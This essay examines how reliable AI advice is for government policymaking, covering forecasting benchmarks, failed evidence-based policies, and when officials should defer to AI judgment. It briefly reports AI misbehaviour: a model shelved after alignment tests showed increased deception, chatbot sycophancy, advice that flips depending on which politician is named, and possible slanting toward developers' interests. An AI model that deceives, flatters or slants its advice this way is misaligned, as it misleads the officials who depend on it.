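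### What will happen

The evidence on AI's reliability is best for forecasting, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score only by giving their real estimate.

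*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) includes a question that a finance ministry might ask. Systems had to forecast, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The Office for National Statistics published the answer on 13 August. The benchmark is a back-test, meaning that systems forecast past events using only information from before the forecast date. Back-tests are quick, but information about the outcome can leak in, so *AI forecasting in 2026* treats them as unreliable proof that AI equals the best human forecasters.

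ForecastBench avoids the leak by asking about events that have not happened yet. Its questions come partly from prediction markets and partly from databases of economic and other statistics, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. It compares LLMs with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In 2024 the superforecasters scored 0.096 (lower is better), the general public 0.121 and the best LLM 0.136, or 0.122 when it also saw a crowd's forecast, according to published results collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026). In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead, though Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called the margin modest in *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which makes the benchmark, had concluded that AI models had likely caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity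 with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

This drew two serious objections. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in 2024, so AI systems that keep improving are being compared with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but it is right about the baseline. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) looked at the market questions, where entrants see the current market price. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August, none reliably beat that price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, and 442 did worse. An entrant could have done as well by copying the price. The superforecasters did not reliably beat it either, so these questions can't show much about anyone's skill.

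A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of a frozen human baseline, because people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*) and to 0.26 points in the summer round, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so a minister should prefer a few systems with good records to a poll of many.

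Some sceptics have changed their minds. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they come close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in this view, but the results he cites are public.

The best AI forecasters are about as good as the best human forecasters, and almost certainly better than a minister or most of her officials, on questions that an official source will settle within months. However, the leading systems are mostly specialised products, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts ordinary chatbots about six months behind them. On some subjects, even the best human and AI forecasters do badly. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the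 Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, but AI solved one in November. A ministry that plans its AI policy around such forecasts should allow for large errors, mostly underestimates of progress.

### What would happen if we did X

Ministers mostly want forecasts to help them choose between policies, which requires a different kind of forecast. Alexander distinguishes conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if some condition holds, from causal forecasts, which predict what difference the condition makes. If governments tend to cap rents where rents are already soaring, a forecaster could correctly predict that rents will be high in cities with caps, but the minister would learn nothing about what a cap does.

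Alexander writes that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess how they compare with the average intelligent person. A new benchmark is due within months. AI's parity on ordinary forecasts therefore does not extend to conditional ones, which most policy choices depend on.

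Causal forecasts are harder still to score. People can check Goldman's eclipse prediction by waiting for the day, but they can never observe what rents would have been without the cap. Some firms sell conditional forecasts, and at least one tries to approximate causal forecasts by combining many conditional ones while holding other variables fixed. Alexander knows of no study of how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying a computer strategy game, *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows. This should show whether AI systems can tell the three kinds of question apart, but it will provide less evidence of how well they understand housing markets.

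Randomised experiments with people offer a more realistic test, since the comparison group shows what would have happened otherwise. *CogGym* is the closest to this, though its experiments concern how people think and judge, not how they respond to a tax or a benefit. When researchers repeated the experiments with new participants, the new answers matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62. The models' judgments were also more confident and less varied than people's. This would be a serious fault in a policy forecast, because a policy's success often depends on the minority who respond unusually. Even perfect predictions of experiments would not show whether a result from one place holds in another.

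*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) directly tests predictions about policy consequences, using 1,233 laws, regulations and other measures on AI. It scores predictions of whether a measure passes, whom it affects, and whether it helps or harms those affected.

When predicting whether a bill would pass, a model that read only the bill reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80, where guessing gives 0.50. With information about earlier events, it reached 0.89. A simple rule based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86, so the bill's text alone was less useful than knowing where the bill came from. Identifying the affected groups was much harder. The best F1 score without special training was 0.39, while a small model that Le and colleagues trained on past cases reached 0.62. Models were better at predicting whether a group would gain or lose, and a single model that considered all the groups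 together scored 0.77.

These figures probably understate what current systems can do. Le and colleagues chose a version of GPT-3.5 whose training ended in September 2021 as their main predictor, because newer models may remember what happened. Annotators coded the "right answers" on gains and losses from documents, so these answers reflect what informed people believed a measure did, not a comparison with what would have happened without it.

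One of the simulations produced a plausible but false account. Software agents representing NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed working with the other on an American programme to provide computing for researchers. Both companies did contribute, but as two of six firms that made parallel commitments to the government, with no deal between them. Le and colleagues point out the discrepancy, but a minister reading a fluent paragraph about the alliance would have had no reason to suspect it. They have also stored 68 forecasts about pending measures, which they plan to score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The results will be better evidence than any reconstruction of the past.

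### What ought to be done

No benchmark can show that an AI system reliably judges whether a government should cap rents. Researchers may be able to show that a cap reduced building by a tenth, but not whether letting existing tenants stay in their homes justified that reduction. An evaluator can test parts of a recommendation, such as whether its facts are right, whether it follows from the minister's stated aims and whether it mentions the groups who would lose. A system could pass all these tests and still recommend a policy that reasonable people reject. Its success in forecasting inflation is not evidence that it weighs such trade-offs well.

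### Honesty and the developer's interest

Goldman illustrates bias with a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Such a difference can arise without outright lying, because an interest can influence which questions researchers ask and how they describe the results.

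AI developers have a comparable interest in advice about AI policy, because rules on liability, copyright, safety testing, chip exports and government purchasing can cost them or earn them billions. When an official asks a commercial chatbot whether the law should require safety tests for new models, the company supplying the chatbot is in the same position as the drug company. None of the trials above shows that a developer has slanted its product's answers, but they would not have detected it if one had. A slant could also be unintentional, because the staff who write the guidelines for the model's training may sincerely share their employer's view of regulation.

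Comparing several chatbots is only a partial remedy for bias towards their developers' interests. Developers who sell access to their models disagree with those who give them away about rules for downloadable models, so a difference between their chatbots' answers on that subject could reveal bias. But all of them may prefer light liability, and the minister could learn little from their agreement on that. Officials could also ask one system matched questions about regulating AI firms and, say, aircraft makers, and check whether it describes regulation as more burdensome in one case. When a bill affects the chatbot's supplier, a department has good reason to use the chatbot for finding documents and to get the assessment from someone without a stake.

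A model can also mislead in ways its developer does not want. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (2026) relayed an account of increased deception. A high forecasting score would not have revealed this problem, because forecasting contests reward accurate answers and offer little incentive to deceive. Evaluators therefore have to test honesty separately, in situations where a false answer would serve some purpose.

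## Why evidence-based policies have failed

Evidence-based policy means choosing measures that research has shown to work, preferably in randomised trials, which assign people to a treatment or a comparison group by chance. An adviser who summarises such research correctly can still contribute to a bad policy. What worked in one place may not work in another, or the research may contain an undetected error. Ministers may want evidence only to support a choice they have already made, or may go ahead despite warnings from people who know the service affected. AI analysis makes some of these failures less likely and others more likely.

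### A trial in Tennessee and a law in California

Tennessee's STAR experiment followed about 7,000 children in 79 schools for four years. It randomly assigned pupils and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17, ordinary classes of 22 to 25, or ordinary classes with an extra aide. Children in the small classes did better in reading and maths, and the youngest, poor and minority children gained most. In 1996 California's legislature, hoping for similar gains, voted to pay school districts for each young pupil in a class of about 20 or fewer. The programme cost roughly $1.6 billion a year (Thompson 2009, *How to tell when efficacy will NOT translate into effectiveness*), yet its evaluation found no conclusive link between smaller classes and attainment.

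The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie made this case well known in their book *Evidence-Based Policy*. They ask what else must be true before a result from one place supports a prediction about another. Cartwright (2011), in *Predicting What Will Happen When We Act. What Counts for Warrant?*, sets out the argument a policymaker needs:

1. The measure plays a causal role there (small classes raised scores in Tennessee).
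2. It can play that causal role here too.
3. The support factors it needs are present here, for at least some people.

It follows only that the measure will help some people here. It could still harm more people than it helps.

A measure has a causal role in a place if it helps produce the outcome there. Weinberger (2014), reviewing the book *Evidence-Based Policy*, retells its example of a programme that taught mothers about nutrition. Infants became healthier in Tamil Nadu, but a similar programme failed in Bangladesh. According to the book, mothers-in-law control the family's food in Bangladesh, so teaching mothers did not play the same causal role there.

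Support factors are the other things a measure needs in order to work. Cartwright writes the relationship as an equation for each person *i*:

y(i) = a + b(i)x(i) + z(i)

For each pupil, y is the test score, x is whether the class is small, z covers the other causes of the score and a is a constant. The term b is how much a small class adds to that pupil's score, and it depends on the support factors. A trial estimates the average of b among the pupils who took part. Another state can have the same equation but a much lower average, because fewer of its pupils have the support factors they need to benefit.

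Small classes need good teachers and suitable rooms. In *Will Your Policy Work?*, Cartwright compares these factors to the ingredients of a pancake, because leaving out the eggs gives you no pancake, rather than three-quarters of one. Tennessee had enough teachers and space for its trial. California was cutting the size of its 65,714 classes by about 22%, which takes 28% more classes, or some 18,400 additional teachers. The law passed in the spring and the small classes began that autumn. Schools hired many poorly qualified teachers, and many of the least qualified went to the most disadvantaged schools, whose pupils, according to the Tennessee evidence, had the most to gain. Schools also took space from other activities that help children learn.

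Thompson argues that officials should have been able to predict this, because the policy itself created the shortage. A hidden local custom is much harder to foresee. Cartwright and Hardie recommend two searches before adopting a measure. In a horizontal search, officials list the support factors and check whether each is present. In a vertical search, they ask whether they have described the cause at the right level, for instance as "educate whoever controls the food" instead of "educate the mother". Weinberger objects that the Tamil Nadu result fits "educate whoever supervises the child" equally well, and that the book gives little guidance on choosing between them. He adds that a horizontal search is better at ruling policies out than at justifying them. It would have exposed California's shortage, but officials could not have used it to estimate how much benefit to expect with, say, nine-tenths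 of the teachers the state needed.

The California programme's failure is also less certain than is usually suggested. Schools adopted it so fast that evaluators had few large classes left for comparison. *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms* (Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan) later estimated that smaller classes had a large positive effect on test scores, and that the programme had an even larger indirect effect because pupils moved from private to public schools and changed the mix of children there. If these estimates are right, the programme partly succeeded, though the Tennessee trial alone had not justified the legislature's confidence.

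AI evidence tools help most with the first step of Cartwright's argument. Policy Atlas, built by the British innovation charity Nesta, finds and synthesises policy research from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that 40 people at the health department have taken part in its trials. Cartwright notes that no comparable collections exist for the other two steps, which need theory and local knowledge. Joyce and Cartwright's *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice* warns against inferring from "it worked" that "it works", and then that "it will work here". An official who asks a chatbot whether small classes work risks making these inferences, and a fluent summary of ten trials may make her more confident than one trial would.

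She could instead ask what the policy needs and whether her state has it. An LLM can calculate in seconds how many teachers California needed and suggest dozens of other requirements to check. Used this way, AI should make failures like California's rarer. It will help less with cases like Bangladesh's, where the decisive fact may be known in every village but not recorded in any document the system can search.

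### A debt threshold and its spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt". One of its main results came from sorting the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies by the ratio of public debt to national output (GDP). Growth averaged 4.1% a year when debt was below 30% of GDP, 2.8% in both bands between 30% and 90%, and −0.1% above 90%. Republican congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the House of Representatives passed, used the paper as its only evidence on the effects of high debt. George Osborne, the British finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, often cited the work too.

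Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, repeatedly failed to reproduce the result. His teacher Robert Pollin at first assumed that Herndon was wrong because Reinhart and Rogoff were eminent economists, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Pollin took about a month to change his mind. The public data did not show which series, years and methods the paper had used, so Herndon made no breakthrough until Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet in April 2013.

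*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) identified three main problems. A spreadsheet formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The calculation also left out the years just after the war for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when debt was high and growth mostly strong. It also gave each country equal weight, regardless of how many years the country's debt had been above 90% of GDP. New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, with growth of −7.6% (miscopied as −7.9%), counted as much as Britain's 19 years, which averaged 2.4%.

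Herndon and colleagues worked out what each problem did to average growth above the 90% line:

| Calculation | Average growth |
|---|---|
| All the data, every year counting equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Missing post-war years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Missing years and equal weight per country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying mistake | −0.1% |

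The famous spreadsheet error alone would have changed little. Most of the fall in average growth came from the combination of missing years and weighting, which gave one bad year in New Zealand a seventh of the weight in the result. Weighting is partly a matter of judgment, and Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 successive years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year, but they say that Reinhart and Rogoff never made that argument.

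The corrected average growth rates for the four debt bands are 4.2%, 3.1%, 3.2% and 2.2%. Growth was still about a percentage point lower in the highest band than in the middle two, but it did not collapse. This difference does not show that debt slows growth, since recessions also increase debt. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) replied that politicians and others had often exaggerated or misrepresented their paper. They had a point, since Ryan's plan called the evidence "conclusive", but their own results were also wrong.

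AI has added a cruder error to official reports, the invented citation. In May 2025, the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" commission published a report on children's health. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that several of the studies it cited did not exist. The White House blamed formatting and issued a corrected version. Later that year, Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found similar errors in a report that the consultancy Deloitte had written for the Australian government on a system that penalises jobseekers. It cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a judgment about Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used an LLM.

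Anyone can expose an invented citation by looking it up, whereas Herndon needed Reinhart and Rogoff's own spreadsheet. The failure to check is therefore more alarming in these cases than the use of AI. Two organisations with large staffs published references that apparently nobody had opened. Software can now confirm that a cited work exists, and departments should require every consultant to run this check. It is harder to catch a real study cited for a result it did not report.

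AI could also have caught the debt errors much sooner. An agent with the spreadsheet could test every combination of the disputed choices in minutes and produce the table above. It could do the same for any analysis if the department requires its advisers to hand over their data and calculations. But a chatbot's paragraph on debt and growth may not be based on any calculation that can be rerun. AI should therefore reduce analytical errors where advisers submit their working and increase them where ministers accept prose without it, especially as officials can now produce much more prose than their colleagues have time to check.

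### Evidence chosen to fit the decision

Policy-based evidence is evidence that people seek, select or commission to support a decision they have already made. Each study may be sound, but the choice of what to look for and what to leave out biases the evidence as a whole, and readers usually cannot see that choice.

The American tariffs of April 2025 are a plausible example. Donald Trump had argued for tariffs for decades before his administration set a rate for each country and called the rates "reciprocal", implying that they responded to foreign trade barriers. The formula that observers worked out divides America's deficit in goods with a country by American imports from that country, then halves the result, so it doesn't measure trade barriers. If America imports $100 billion of goods from a country and sells it $60 billion, the deficit is 40% of imports and the tariff is 20%. A country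 too poor to buy many American products can therefore face a very high tariff, and AlgorithmWatch notes that some extremely poor countries did.

The US Trade Representative's office published the formula in a more academic form, before halving:

tariff = (imports − exports) / (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε is how strongly imports respond to prices, and φ is how much of a tariff reaches import prices. The office set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and so have no effect on the result. Citing research by the economist Brent Neiman made the formula appear to have academic support, but Neiman objected that his work supported a value of about 0.95 for φ, which would have reduced the calculated rates to about a quarter of their size.

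The formula's resemblance to chatbots' answers suggests, but does not show, that officials got it from a chatbot. No public record shows that anyone in the administration asked one, and dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest way to turn a deficit into a percentage. The chatbots' answers also included warnings that the method was extremely simplistic and risky, so if officials did use a chatbot, they disregarded those warnings.

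Tests by AlgorithmWatch give better reason to worry about AI and policy-based evidence. AlgorithmWatch sent LLMs prompts like those an official might write, asking for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty. In one case, changing only the politician the writer was addressing, from a prominent Social Democrat to a prominent Christian Democrat, reversed the answer about which policy the evidence "most strongly supports". AlgorithmWatch describes the tests as small, and similar changes often had no such effect. But some official guidance on writing prompts encourages users to say who the advice is for, so an official could get slanted evidence by following it.

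A minister who wanted a one-sided case used to need an official or consultant willing to write it, and some of them would argue back. A chatbot can now write one in a minute, and sycophancy may slant its answers even when nobody wants a biased one. AI therefore probably makes policy-based evidence more common. Officials can reduce the risk of accidental bias by leaving the minister's name and views out of the request, and by asking separately for the best evidence against the preferred option. These steps won't stop an official who wants a one-sided case.

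### The probation reform

Probation services supervise offenders in the community. In 2013 the Ministry of Justice began to replace 35 public probation trusts in England and Wales under a programme called Transforming Rehabilitation. A new national service took the highest-risk offenders, and 21 companies took the rest. From February 2015 eight mainly private suppliers ran these companies, under contracts that linked part of their pay to reductions in reoffending. The ministry expected reoffending to fall by 3.7 percentage points and the programme to bring economic benefits of £10.4 billion, according to the National Audit Office's audit, *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019).

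Payment by results suited probation badly. Data on proven reoffending take two years to arrive, and housing, jobs and drug treatment also affect reoffending, so nobody could say what a particular company had achieved. The ministry had also tested its plans against a fall of only 2% in the companies' work, but two years into the contracts the work was 16% to 48% below expectations. By March 2018 the companies faced combined losses of £294 million over the life of the contracts, instead of the expected profits of £269 million. Some pilots had ended early and others had never started. A parliamentary committee found that the ministry had rushed so that it could sign contracts before the 2015 election (reported in Clinks, 2019).

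The ministry ended the contracts 14 months early. By the auditors' estimate, the contracts cost at least £467 million more than their original terms required, made up of £296 million in extra payments to the companies and at least £171 million for termination. The whole programme cost up to £2.3 billion, which was still less than the £3.7 billion the ministry had planned to spend.

Between 2011 and March 2017, the proportion of offenders who reoffended fell by 2.5 percentage points, while the number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%. These figures cannot isolate the effect of the reform, because they include offenders whom probation services did not supervise and begin years before the companies took over. For much the same reason, the ministry could not tell which company deserved payment. The evidence on recalls to prison is clearer. The reform extended supervision to people released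 from short prison sentences, and their share of all recalls rose from 3% to 36% between January 2015 and September 2018. The National Audit Office attributes the rise directly to that extension.

Laura Gilbert, the former head of the Incubator for AI, cites this reform in her case for new policymaking tools. She argues that policies nearly always fail because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws, especially of the people who have to deliver them. She wrongly attributes the whole £467 million to early termination, and the parliamentary warning she cites dates from 2016, after the contracts had begun, but her main argument doesn't depend on these details. An LLM given the draft contracts could have generated questions about when the ministry would learn the results, how it would separate one company's effect from everything else, and what would happen if the work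 fell by 20% instead of 2%. Even a team making policy overnight has time to use an LLM this way.

An AI critic also has no career to protect. Gilbert describes ministers whose misunderstandings nobody present has the standing or incentive to correct. A junior official could more safely hand over a list of AI-generated questions than raise them herself. The prime minister's data science team has begun work of this kind. *Rewiring the State* (Mulgrew, 2026) mentions "operational delivery red-teaming", which presumably means deliberately looking for ways a plan would fail in practice.

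However, people did object to the probation reform. Napo, the probation officers' union, says it repeatedly warned of the risks from the start, and Dearden (2019) reported that the justice secretary, Chris Grayling, ignored warnings. Gilbert herself writes that the ministry went ahead over the objections of probation staff. The ministry's narrow test of workloads fits her diagnosis of a missing question, but its decision to proceed despite these objections does not. An AI critique might have carried more weight than the union's, because ministers could not have dismissed it as a complaint from staff who opposed privatisation. But it would also have been easier to ignore, because a chatbot cannot resign, strike or speak to a newspaper.

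Gilbert's own experience suggests that good analysis is often ignored. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) reports her account of policy experts who dismissed her data models. Her other example from the justice ministry is its 2022 order that prison staff stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert objects that nobody seems to have consulted decades of research on how labels affect people. AI could have summarised that research quickly, but government sources presented the order as an end to "woke" language, so its supporters may not have cared what the research showed.

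A model also cannot fully replace the people who deliver a service. It can play a probation officer and raise sensible concerns, but only real officers know that a hostel has closed or that two local agencies no longer speak to each other. MacQuillan, in *Public policymaking*, argues more broadly that AI cannot address the structural problems that prevent change. Departments may learn more from meetings with staff if they use simulated objections to prepare, but they will lose information they now have if they use the simulations instead of meeting staff.

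An AI critic can also find something wrong with every plan, including good ones. Ministers will soon stop reading its warnings if they can't tell the serious ones from the rest. Testing a model on the probation plans of 2013 would be a weak test of its foresight, since the audits are probably in its training data. A department would instead have to record the model's objections to new policies, with a probability for each, and check years later which ones came true.

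## Whether officials should replace their own judgment with AI advice or weigh the two

Suppose a department has kept such a record for several years, and its AI system has been right more often than the officials who use it. An official reads the system's forecast for a new scheme and disagrees. According to the preemption view, she should adopt the forecast and stop using her own reasons about the scheme. According to the total-evidence view, she should treat the forecast as a strong reason and weigh it with her others.

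### The track-record argument

The best-known argument for preemption comes from Raz, and Zagzebski applies it to belief. It has three premises:

1. The source is right more often than I am on questions of this kind.
2. If I weigh my own reasons against its judgment, I will sometimes depart from that judgment.
3. When I depart from it, I will be wrong more often than if I had followed it.

If an AI system is more reliable than an official, and she cannot tell when it is wrong, she will be right most often by always following it. Suppose that the AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the official on 70, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If the official sticks to her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will get 80 questions right instead of 90.

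Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which people and rats guess whether the next light will be green or red. If the light is green 75% of the time, people guess green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, gives three replies. First, someone can follow a source every time without discarding her own reasons, because the source's word may outweigh them. Second, Raz and Zagzebski let people stop treating a source as an authority when it makes an outrageous claim, such as a doctor's prescription for 4,000 pills. But to recognise a claim as outrageous, a patient has to compare it with what she already knows, which is a kind of weighing. Third, following the source except when you know it is wrong would be more accurate than always following it. If the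 official in the example overrules the AI on seven questions and is right on five, she gets 93 questions right.

Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, doubts that laypeople can tell when to overrule an expert. They are rarely in a position to know that an expert is wrong, and their confidence is a poor guide because people who know little about a subject are often sure of false things. This is a good reason for a new minister to be wary of her hunches, but a weaker one for a housing specialist. Whether an official can tell when the system is wrong depends on the person and the question, so a department can test this by recording every case in which an official overrules the system and later counting how many of those decisions were right.

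### Evidence that the source has already counted

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption with an argument that does not depend on following the source every time. They argue that an expert's judgment affects a layperson's own reasons in the same way that learning about misleading lighting affects the evidence of colour. If some objects look red to you, you have a reason to believe they are red. If you then learn that a red lamp is shining on them, their appearance is no longer evidence of their colour, however vivid it is.

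Hexsel reconstructs the argument in terms of degrees of confidence. Suppose an AI system gives a benefit scheme an 80% chance of meeting its target, having already allowed for the low take-up of an earlier scheme. An official who lowers the figure to 75% because of that low take-up has counted the same fact twice. She also has reason to believe that the system assesses such facts better than she does, so she should expect her figure to be less accurate than the system's.

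Jäger replies that you learn something new when you find out that an authority relied on the same fact as you, because this suggests that the fact is a good reason. That is true, but this discovery supports the authority's figure and gives the official no grounds for adjusting it.

The argument has limits, which Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, sets out. It works only if the layperson has no reason to think that:

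- she holds relevant evidence that the expert lacks;
- the expert's judgment rests on matters outside the expert's own field; or
- the evidence reasonably supports more than one answer.

Grundmann considers such cases unusual, but they are common in government. An official may have read an unpublished evaluation. A housing forecast may depend on planning law, interest rates and local politics. Two careful economists can give different odds of success for an untried scheme. This version of preemption therefore covers much less of policymaking than it first seems to. It does apply to a minister who has skimmed three published studies on rent control and wants to correct a reliable AI system that has processed all three.

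Philosophers still disagree about preemption. Grundmann's *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) answers the ten most common objections to it. Hauswald's *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* criticises the qualified versions, arguing that some cannot explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Others, including Jäger, reject preemption as a general rule but accept that it may be appropriate when the layperson has no idea of the answer and knows the authority is highly reliable.

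### Three objections and how they apply to AI

Lange argues that three standard objections to preemption are even more serious when the authority is an AI system. One is that authorities overlook things. Jäger illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who carefully planned a flight as a trainee pilot. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at a different altitude and by another route, gave no reason and took off. The instructor seems not to have known Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good. Lange thinks that an AI system's high success rate will lead users to assume that it has already considered their reasons. That assumption is especially risky in government, where many important facts are in unpublished files or known only to local staff.

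Another objection, from Lackey, is that people who grow up in a cult or among white supremacists may conscientiously judge the group's leaders to be reliable, because the group taught them how to judge. Preemption then requires them to set aside the evidence that could correct them. Jäger answers that such leaders are not authorities if an authority must really be better placed to know. This protects the definition but does not help the followers. Lange extends the objection to AI systems, which influence what their users read and so what users compare the systems' answers with. A department would face this problem if the same model summarised the evidence, drafted the advice and checked the draft. Lange adds that AI systems show few signs of failure, such as hesitation. This is too pessimistic about chatbots, because an official can ask one the same question twice in different words and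 see whether the answers conflict.

The third objection is that preemption makes people give up good reasons. Jäger argues that someone who believes something for sound reasons is worse off if she stops basing her belief on them and relies only on another person's word. Lange thinks the loss is greater with AI because many systems return a verdict without any reasons to replace her own. This applies to a forecasting system that outputs only a probability, but chatbots supply as many arguments as the user wants, including bad ones.

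Another of Lackey's points may be the most important for governments. Someone who relies wholly on an authority has no need to collect other evidence, so she has very little left if she later loses faith in it. A department that has disbanded its own estimating team could be in the same position when a supplier withdraws a model or a serious error comes to light.

### Lange's four exceptions

Lange's alternative is strong deference by default. If an AI system has a well-established advantage, a user should accept its output unless:

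1. the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
2. there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
3. a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees; or
4. the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total-evidence view, but when no exception applies, the user defers. Grundmann's preemption view also allows for unshared evidence and disagreement among experts, so an official following either view would do nearly the same thing. In practice, she mainly needs to be able to tell when an exception applies.

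An official can often tell that a question is outside the tested domain if someone has listed the kinds of question on which the system has a record. The list would include forecasts that an official figure will settle within months, but not most questions about what difference a policy would make. It would not catch every problem. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that authority on a particular question depends on how well founded that particular belief is. A system that forecasts rents well on average may have almost no data on one town. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the conditions for default deference, and gives narrow medical-imaging tools as an example that comes close.

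Bias is much harder for one official to detect, because she sees only a few answers. AlgorithmWatch had to send matched prompts to discover that naming a different politician could reverse a chatbot's advice. A central team could run such tests regularly and tell departments the results. An official can still use a simpler check, adapted from Hexsel's reply to Lackey. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey discusses experts who abuse the people who trust them, such as a doctor who assaults a patient and calls it a routine procedure. Hexsel replies that the patient can reason that the doctor would call it routine whether or not it was, so his saying so is no evidence that it is. If a chatbot praises every plan an official shows it, she can likewise reason that its praise is no evidence that a plan is good.

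The exception for new evidence is the easiest to use. An official usually knows whether an evaluation is unpublished, and she can add it to her request and ask again. *Reflection and disagreement* (Elga, 2007) gives a principle close to this one, that someone who completely defers to an adviser's judgment should believe what they expect the adviser would believe after seeing their extra evidence. An official often has to guess how a human expert would respond to the evidence, but an AI system will produce a new answer in seconds. Because AI systems can be sycophantic, she should supply the evaluation without revealing what she thinks it shows. She should also write down the evidence before overruling the system, since anyone who dislikes a forecast can think of something it left out.

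An official can easily notice that another source disagrees with the system, but must still decide whether that source is comparably reliable, which is the novice's original problem. The exception also compares the system with only one other source at a time, though two advisers who are each less reliable than the system may together provide as much evidence as it does.

### Three advisers and one policy

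Suppose that a minister thinks a training scheme is as likely to work as not. An AI system that is right 90% of the time predicts that it will work. Two human advisers, who are right 70% and 80% of the time, predict that it will not. Assume that all three make their errors independently, and that each is equally accurate about schemes that work and schemes that don't. Each prediction then multiplies the odds by a ratio, as in Goldman's treatment of agreement among experts:

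| Advice | Ratio | Odds that the scheme works | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| AI system: it will work | 0.9 / 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| First human: it will not | 0.3 / 0.7 | 9 to 2.33 | 79% |
| Second human: it will not | 0.2 / 0.8 | 9 to 9.33 | 49% |

The minister is now almost as unsure as she was before she heard any advice. If she had followed only the most reliable adviser, she would have been 90% confident. Under Lange's rule she might well do that, because neither human is as reliable as the AI system. Grundmann's version of preemption handles the case better, because it lets a layperson use what she knows about other people's judgments. His example is 1,000 laypeople who are only slightly better than chance at mental arithmetic. If they all reach the same answer independently, they outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. If each layperson is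 right 51% of the time, 55 of them are enough.

The probability that a scheme will work also depends on how often similar schemes do. If only one in five works, the same three predictions together give a probability of 19%, and the AI system's prediction alone would give only 69%, even though the system is right 90% of the time. A minister who knows how often similar schemes have failed should use that knowledge, unless the system has given her a probability that already accounts for it.

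Now suppose both human advisers consulted the same chatbot, which was not the minister's system. The second adviser passed on its answer, which is right 80% of the time. The first did the same but misread it one time in six, so he is right only 70% of the time. Once the minister has heard from the second adviser, the first gives her no further information, so his ratio becomes 1. The odds are now 9 to 4, and the probability that the scheme will work is 69% instead of 49%, even though both advisers gave her the same advice as before. If they had also done some work of their own, the right probability would be somewhere between 49% and 69%.

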